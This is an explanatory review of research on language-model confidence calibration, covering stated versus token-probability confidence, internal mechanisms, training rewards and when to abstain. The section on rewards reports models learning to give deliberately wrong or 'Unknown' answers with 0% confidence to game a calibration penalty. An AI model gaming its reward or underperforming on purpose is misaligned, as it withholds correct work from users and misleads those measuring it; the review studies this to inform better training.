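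These are good results, but a quiz with known answers is an easy test of calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models tested. Almost all the models had their largest errors at the highest confidence levels.

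Stated confidence matched correctness much less well in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model estimated its chance of resolving them at 61.7% on average, but it resolved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas assigning 10% to every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. Its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved, so they were still somewhat useful for ranking.

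Agents show the same pattern when they estimate their chances before starting work. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models how likely they were to complete command-line tasks, given only the descriptions. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so these two gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

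A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the DeepSeek model's ECE was only 0.029 when it stated its confidence along with each answer, but on questions that easy, a model that stated "90%" regardless of the question would also look well calibrated. The AUROC of 0.956 suggests that the DeepSeek model's confidence did tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, though this result rests on few errors.

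### Why one model gets different verdicts

The same DeepSeek model's ECE was much higher, at 0.133, when it rated the same answers in a separate request. Marking errors can make a model appear overconfident, because a correct answer given with 95% confidence counts as a confident mistake if it is marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic marking had rejected four of the model's correct answers, for instance because a name was slightly longer than the one on the answer sheet.

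Kim and Kang measured how much such choices affect the comparison between stated confidence and token probability. They asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four sets, requesting a best guess and a probability for each. They kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness grades fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. One version used the question alone, and the other used the original prompt.

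With the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57, well below the 0.70 of stated confidence. With the original prompt, their AUROC was 0.76, higher than that of stated confidence, and the average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.15 to 0.73. The change of prompt clearly changed which method was better in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set when judged by AUROC, and in eight when judged by ECE.

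Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking only for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, removed the average lead of stated confidence in AUROC. A plausible reason is that without this instruction, much of the probability goes to full-sentence replies. In multiple-choice tests with single-letter replies, the context mattered much less and never changed which method had the best AUROC. Prompt choices like these may explain part of the disagreement between the 2023 studies.

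Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, models gave a correct answer about 11 points more confidence in its standard form than under an accepted alternative name. They gave the correct answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less. When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer about 4 points more than another model's, although the prompt didn't show where either answer came from.

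### Whose answer is it?

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Across six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, attributing the answer to the model raised P(True) by an average of 16 points, a stated percentage by 18, and a rating on a scale from "very low" to "very high" by 27. The effect on stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

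This suggests an easy remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. Doing so cut the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. However, the researchers asked about all four options of every multiple-choice question, so three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong. Almost anything that lowers confidence would reduce ECE there. The benefit is likely to be smaller in an application that rates only the answer the model chose, and the remedy could even make the model underconfident.

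The same design helps to explain a disagreement about post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that it harms calibration, while *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* concludes that it helps. But the figures in both studies show that it harms the calibration of token probabilities. In all six Qwen3 models that the second, larger study tested before and after post-training, the ECE of these probabilities rose, for example from 0.31 to 0.36 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

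The studies do conflict on stated percentages. The larger study found that post-training lowered the ECE in all six, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a large increase. But the larger study rated the answers that models had chosen, and the other rated every option in turn. A chat model that readily approves any answer it is shown would do much worse on the second test.

### Does the number measure correctness at all?

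In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

The experiment had two stages. A model first answered a question and then rated its confidence, with no hint of what was coming. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between committing, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, and abstaining, which would replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran could then ask how well the first-stage confidence predicted each of two things, using the same questions:

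gap = AUROC for predicting commit or abstain − AUROC for predicting right or wrong

Four models without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B) answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. Confidence chosen from a ten-level scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. Calibrated token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. If confidence is useful for the decision only because it tracks correctness, one might expect a gap near zero. The median gap was 0.13 for confidence chosen from the scale and about 0.02 for token probabilities.

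Stated confidence also predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16. Token probabilities compared less favorably with stated confidence in these models. Stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could obtain token probabilities. One likely reason is that a reasoning model resolves most of its uncertainty before it writes the final answer, so the probability of that last token reveals little.

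A gap between how well stated confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness doesn't prove much by itself. If a model stated its own estimate of its chance of being right and abstained whenever that estimate was below 50%, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly, since some answers at 40% are right and some at 80% are wrong. Kumaran raises this objection and tries to answer it by removing from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

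That rules out random noise as the explanation for the remainder, but not a consistent mistake. For example, if a model always overrates answers that contain a famous name, the error will raise its stated confidence and make it more likely to commit to those answers, without making them more likely to be right. The remainder would then look exactly as Kumaran found it, even if the model was estimating correctness badly. Kumaran allows that a poor estimate can still count as confidence. The difference hardly matters to a user, because in both cases a high number is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

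Every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. A simple classifier using these activations predicted the model's later choice of whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. For activations at the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Kumaran then took a direction in the activations associated with stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and shifted the activations along the remainder. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

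### When is the confidence computed?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer, or forms an assessment while answering and looks it up later. The tests mainly used Gemma 3 27B, which answered without written reasoning.

A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activations at one token can't depend on later ones. The line break right after the answer comes before the request for a confidence rating. If the model computes confidence only on request, its activations at that line break shouldn't contain anything resembling it.

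Pushing the model's activations towards high or low confidence changed the rating it later gave. At an earlier position in the text, the effect was strongest around layers 21 to 25, while at the last token before the rating it was strongest at layers 30 to 35. This fits an assessment that forms early and moves forward when needed.

To test whether the line break stores confidence rather than just a summary of the answer, the researchers swapped its activations between questions. When a confident answer received the activations from an unconfident one, its rating fell, though its text was the same. Swaps between two equally confident answers did not consistently raise or lower the rating. In another test, the researchers scrambled the model's access to the answer, and restoring only the line break partly recovered the original rating. The line break therefore does store an assessment of the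 answer, but it is probably not the only source of the rating. The stored assessment also predicted the rating better than token probabilities alone did, so the rating reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were.

### Accuracy and confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two predictors on activations from smaller models. The first, a linear predictor, used activations recorded while a model was only answering questions to estimate how often it would get each question right over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, these estimates correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. The second predicted the model's stated confidence that it would answer correctly, using activations recorded while the model stated that confidence without giving an answer.

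If the stated number drew on the accuracy signal, the two predictors should rely on similar directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between their directions, which would be 1 if they were the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The direction for stated confidence did control the output. Pushing the activations along it moved Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they write the number.

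The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions is hard to interpret. Activations have thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles, and two predictors can use different directions and still give correlated results. The angle also depends on how one finds the directions. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for a solution and a confidence together. They call this reasoning contamination and recommend asking for the confidence in a separate run.

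### Which findings conflict?

The studies of internal mechanisms cover few models and don't all examine the same kind of confidence.

| Study | Models examined internally | When the model stated its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 3 27B; also Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B | After answering |
| Kumaran | Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B | After answering |
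| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B | Without answering, or together with the answer |

The two Kumaran papers are compatible, and the later one builds on the earlier. A model can store an assessment of its answer as it responds, and that assessment can be better suited to deciding whether to commit to the answer than to detecting errors. In the models tested since the earlier paper, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain had almost no relation to correctness. This weakens the earlier interpretation of that part as a richer evaluation of the answer.

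Miao and Ungar's separate directions are also consistent with this account. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found a cosine similarity of −0.01 between the directions for correctness and for the later choice. But Miao and Ungar made good predictions of accuracy before the model had answered, while Kumaran's classifier was close to chance at the end of the question. The difference may come from the questions, since it is fairly easy to predict which of a mixed set of problems a model will usually solve, and much harder to predict whether a particular answer to an obscure factual question will be right.

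The studies disagree most about whether a model should solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. Miao and Ungar warn that doing both together makes the rating worse, whereas Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models, which did both in one reply, were better calibrated. Model type explains some of the disagreement. Miao and Ungar studied models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no special training in long reasoning, and the non-reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested also didn't become better calibrated as they worked through a problem. But those models did improve after seeing examples of careful reasoning, so combining the two tasks doesn't always make the rating worse. Meyer and colleagues also found lower expected calibration error (ECE) for both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 when the model gave its confidence with the answer than when they asked for it afterwards,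 though for Claude the separate request gave a slightly better ranking of right and wrong answers.

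## Can a model be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Training can stop a model from stating about 90% confidence for nearly every answer. It can bring the expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.05 on questions similar to those in training, but results on new tasks are weaker. The method used to score stated confidence matters, because some plausible methods teach a model to exaggerate, or even to answer wrongly on purpose.

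### Why squared error works and absolute error doesn't

Training can only compare a model's stated confidence with the outcome, because nobody knows the true chance that a given answer is right. The outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training penalty must therefore be lowest, on average, when the model states the true chance.

Squared error has this property. If the true chance is p and the model states q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. The expected penalty is

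p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. A penalty whose expected value is lowest at the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Averaged over many answers, this one is the Brier score.

If the penalty is absolute error, its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end, and a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever p is below. The table shows both penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

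| Stated confidence | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Another proper rule is the log penalty, which is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%, which causes problems when the same training also has to teach the model to answer well.

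### Training on observed accuracy

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example texts, so teaching it to state its confidence requires examples that include one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, made such examples for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from arithmetic questions. They sorted the questions into narrow types, had GPT-3 answer 100 of each type, and used the share it got right as the confidence for every answer of that type. This gave about 10,000 examples. The researchers admit that these confidences were crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

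The training covered only addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested GPT-3 on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These are the Brier scores (lower is better):

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
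| Trained probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Training transferred well to the first new task, although the model was underconfident because the questions were easier than the ones it had trained on. On the second new task, its stated confidence was no better than a single fixed value for every answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without confidence labels. When a model is about to write its percentage, it has a probability for each number from 0 to 100. Their method, also called ConfTuner, applies squared error to all of these numbers at once:

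loss = Σ (probability of stating i%) × (outcome − i/100)²

Suppose an answer is wrong, and the model is equally likely to state 90% or 20%. The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.425, and training reduces it by making the model less likely to state 90% and more likely to state lower numbers. Over many answers, the expected loss is lowest when the model always states the percentage nearest to the true chance that its answer is right. The only labels needed for training are whether each answer was right.

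The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets, which cover school maths, trivia, implicit reasoning and popular misconceptions.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE on the other four, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
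| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

For all three models, ConfTuner had a lower average expected calibration error than two earlier training methods and a method that averages confidence across three prompts. Qwen improved much less than the other two models and stayed badly overconfident even on the training task. Although the models had trained only on percentages, they also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones when they stated their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low".

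### A training set with no low confidences

Supervised training can fail because of the examples it leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with a plan and success criteria fixed in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the share of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers.

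The training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low targets. The model usually got a question right all ten times or never, so almost every remaining example had a target near 95%, and the model could fit the data well by stating 95% every time.

A follow-up experiment, not in the original plan, put the excluded questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned more than the format. But the model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The loss of accuracy remained. An application could use this confidence to choose which answers to recheck, but shouldn't show it to users as a percentage.

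Targets built from repeated answers make absolute error less of a problem, because the model no longer has to match an outcome of 0 or 1. If the target is 0.7, stating 70% gives zero error. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses absolute error with such targets, plus a bonus for correct answers. Its target starts from the share of ten answers that were right, then adds as much as a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, depending on how scattered the wrong answers are. A question the model always gets wrong with the same answer has a target of 0.25.

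On trivia and common-sense questions, this training reduced Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.265 to 0.075. Using the plain share of right answers as the target gave 0.102, and a method based on the log penalty gave 0.098. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. The adjusted target's better calibration is surprising, because that target is never below the observed accuracy and is often above it. The adjustment may offset some other bias in the training.

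### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often train reasoning models this way with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

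Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09.

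They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they removed some of the passages needed to answer, so that the model would face real uncertainty. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. They compared this with methods including ordinary training for correctness, alone or with a second model trained to predict whether the first was right. The "other tasks" are six sets of questions the model hadn't trained on.

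| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's advantage over the second model was larger on new tasks than on the original one, and RLCR needed only one model. But an ECE of 0.21 is still high. After similar training on maths problems, RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, but the second model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. Adding a short supervised stage before RLCR eliminated this difference in AUROC, but reduced accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

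Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward to the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

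RLCR didn't make the model's confidences fully consistent. If a question has only one right answer, the model's confidences in different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on new tasks they often exceeded it.

### When answering wrongly pays

RLCR's reward needs its correctness term. If the reward were only the negative squared error, an answer with a 70% chance of being right and an accurately stated confidence would have an expected reward of −0.21. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would be useless, but it would be perfectly calibrated and earn a higher reward of 0.

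Even with a correctness reward, a model gains by giving up on its harder questions if the confidence penalty is too large. If the penalty is twice the squared error, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With the log penalty at full weight, the expected reward is negative when p is below about 0.65.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models really learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing passages and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

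| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, doubling the penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions. Some trained models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, even to questions they could have answered. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a developer who tested it only on the first set would have missed the problem.

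Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards avoid this incentive, and found that these can still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Some penalise the model less for stating 80% than for stating 60% when the true chance is 70%, and others do the reverse. In three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the first kind generally led to higher confidence than the second, so a developer could choose a reward that favours caution. However, on one set of maths problems, the most cautious reward reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly.

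### Confidence values that the model never tries

Even a sound reward can train a model only through the responses it writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that their stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

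This slows learning in a way that they could calculate. The training signal for a particular confidence value is proportional to

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If a model states 30% confidence in one of every thousand responses, training will push it only slightly towards stating 30%, even when 30% is the best number.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE on the training problems but didn't raise its AUROC. The model had shifted its usual confidence scores to fit its average accuracy without learning which answers were doubtful. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, RLCR did help with ranking when results were averaged over eight maths test sets, where the trained model's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original.

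Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, but the targets separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model practises the whole range. They train it on the target confidence for all the chosen responses, but on the reasoning only from the correct ones.

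When RLCR started from this supervised stage, its average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on the eight maths sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. Its average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on the maths sets and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the others. Both averages also improved for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. The supervised stage alone made the ranking worse on the other questions, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61, so it doesn't replace the reinforcement learning. Together with the Gemma experiment, these results suggest that a training set needs plenty of low confidences for a model to learn when to use them.

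### Scoring answers against each other

An application that withholds doubtful answers needs to rank answers well by confidence more than it needs exact percentages. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue that rewards such as RLCR's are badly suited to this because they score each answer on its own, which pushes every confidence towards 0 or 1. But under squared error, a model that can't tell whether its answer is right does best by stating the probability that it is right, even when that is far from 0 or 1. The RLCR model in their tests did, however, use only a few round values, such as 0.8 and 0.9, which leaves many answers tied.

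Their method, CARE, calculates part of the reward from a pool of answers to different questions:

1. The model answers 12 questions 32 times each, with a confidence each time, which gives a pool of 384 answers.
2. A program sorts the pool by confidence and finds the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping errors among them within a limit, such as 5%.
3. Right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it earn a reward. The opposite placements incur a penalty. Both grow with distance from the threshold.
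4. The program repeats this for several error limits and adds rewards for using a wide variety of confidence values.

The full reward also includes correctness and squared error. The main measure of success was coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of answers that an application could accept with at most 5% of them wrong. All these results are for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training questions | Test questions | RLCR | CARE |
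|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Maths | Other tasks | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | Other tasks | 12.3% | 23.6% |

CARE's accuracy matched or exceeded RLCR's except in the second row, where it was three points lower. Coverage at 5% risk somewhat exaggerates the contrast. If 6% of the answers in a model's highest confidence group are wrong, this coverage will usually be zero, even if the model ranks the rest fairly well. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage fell from 19.3% to 12.5% in the first row but only from 38.7% to 37.7% in the second. On a smaller Gemma model, CARE raised coverage on HotpotQA from zero to 58.2% but lowered it from 7.8% to 5.0% on new tasks.

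CARE's threshold reward is not a proper scoring rule. If the threshold is fixed, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating 100% confidence, as it would under absolute error. The rewards for variety counteract this incentive. Removing one of them reduced coverage on maths from 42.4% to 30.2%, and removing the other reduced it to 20.1%. Removing the squared-error term, the only part that directly rewards calibration, barely changed coverage. Good coverage is therefore not evidence that CARE's percentages are accurate enough to show to users.

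### Training for what the reader concludes

Readers also judge confidence from tone and detail, which a stated number can't control. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore trains a model on how a listener reacts to the whole response. Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second copy of the model, acting as the listener, estimated whether it would accept each one. The listener tended to judge answers by its own knowledge, so the researchers removed the answer from each response, leaving only the phrasing.

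They then ranked right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected as the best results, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted. They used these rankings to build about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and trained three models to prefer the better ones. The AUROC of the simulated listener's acceptance was an average of 20.7 points higher than with the untrained models, and 13.3 points higher than with models trained only to prefer correct answers.

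A test with people gave a similar result for Mistral-7B. Five annotators accepted or rejected its answers as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game, and the researchers left out questions whose answers the annotators knew. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, but nearly the same number of right answers (31 and 30). The difference in wrong answers is large, but comes from fewer than 80 questions per model.

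The trained model also began to say that it didn't know, though none of its training examples did. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, the share of its answers judged truthful rose from 27% to 55%, while the share judged informative fell from 99% to 90%. It also learned to sound more authoritative when it was right, sometimes rudely, as when it added "Duh" to a correct answer about Pearl Harbor.

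An answer of several sentences contains many claims, and a single confidence level can't cover them all. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define such an answer as calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps to write calibrated paragraphs.

First, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same subject, and Anthropic's Claude 2 combined them into one summary that gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. Training on these summaries taught the model to include confidences in its text. Second, the model wrote a paragraph related to a trivia question, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

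In the tests by Tan and colleagues, a model could avoid the log penalty by deliberately choosing a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. That strategy doesn't work here, because a paragraph gets a high reward only if it leads the reader towards the right answer. An uncertain model therefore does best to mention several possibilities with suitable probabilities.

Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated when the model had this training than when it had reinforcement learning for factual accuracy alone, and they were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The training also carried over to writing biographies, which it hadn't included. In one biography, the model stated 75% confidence that the racing car designer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% that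 he had designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus. When Band and colleagues checked the claims in 500 people's biographies against Wikipedia, the confidences were reasonably calibrated throughout the text. The share of correct claims also rose, though partly because the model made vaguer ones. In the question tests, the researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, so the results apply best to people who depend entirely on the text.

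## When should a low-confidence answer be withheld or made less specific?

When an answer is doubtful, an application can assert less instead of searching or trying again. It can abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". It can also cut the doubtful claims from a longer reply, or give a broader answer, such as "in the 1880s" for "in 1884". All of these avoid some errors but also withhold some correct information from the user.

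### When is an answer worth giving?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and withholding an answer scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing is worthwhile even when the answer is unlikely to be right.

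The formula needs the true chance that an answer is right, but the application has only an estimate. The overconfident model in the twenty-answer example stated 90% for ten answers, of which six were right, and 60% for ten more, of which five were right. With a penalty of 3, the application gives the ten 90% answers and withholds the others. If the stated confidence were accurate, nine of those ten would be right, for a score of 9 − 3 = 6. But only six are right and four are wrong, so the score is 6 − 12 = −6, which is worse than withholding all twenty.

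The error rate among answers above a confidence threshold also depends on how their confidence is distributed and how well it is calibrated. If confidence is calibrated and the answers above a 75% threshold are spread evenly between 75% and 100%, 12.5% of them will be wrong. If accuracy is instead 15 points below confidence at every level, 27.5% will be wrong, and the application needs a 90% threshold to exclude answers with less than a 75% chance of being right. If the model is underconfident, users see fewer errors than the threshold allows for, but the application withholds answers that were worth giving.

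### Ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests don't penalize wrong answers. A right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get none, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces errors by abstaining can appear to make a model worse.

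OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

These figures are from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, but any penalty above about 0.04 for each wrong answer reverses the order. The more cautious model still answered too often for most purposes. 54% of its answers were wrong, so with a penalty of 1 it would score slightly lower than a model that never answered.

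The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain. (The 2025 paper mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2; its own formula gives 3.) They tested the idea in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). When told in the question that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so it had evidently been withholding some answers that it could get right.

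Stating a penalty of 1 also improved the scores of four larger models under that penalty. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that they still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better never to answer.

Users rarely say how heavily a wrong answer should be penalized, as the researchers acknowledge, and the right penalty depends on the question. For example, inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing a meaning for an acronym.

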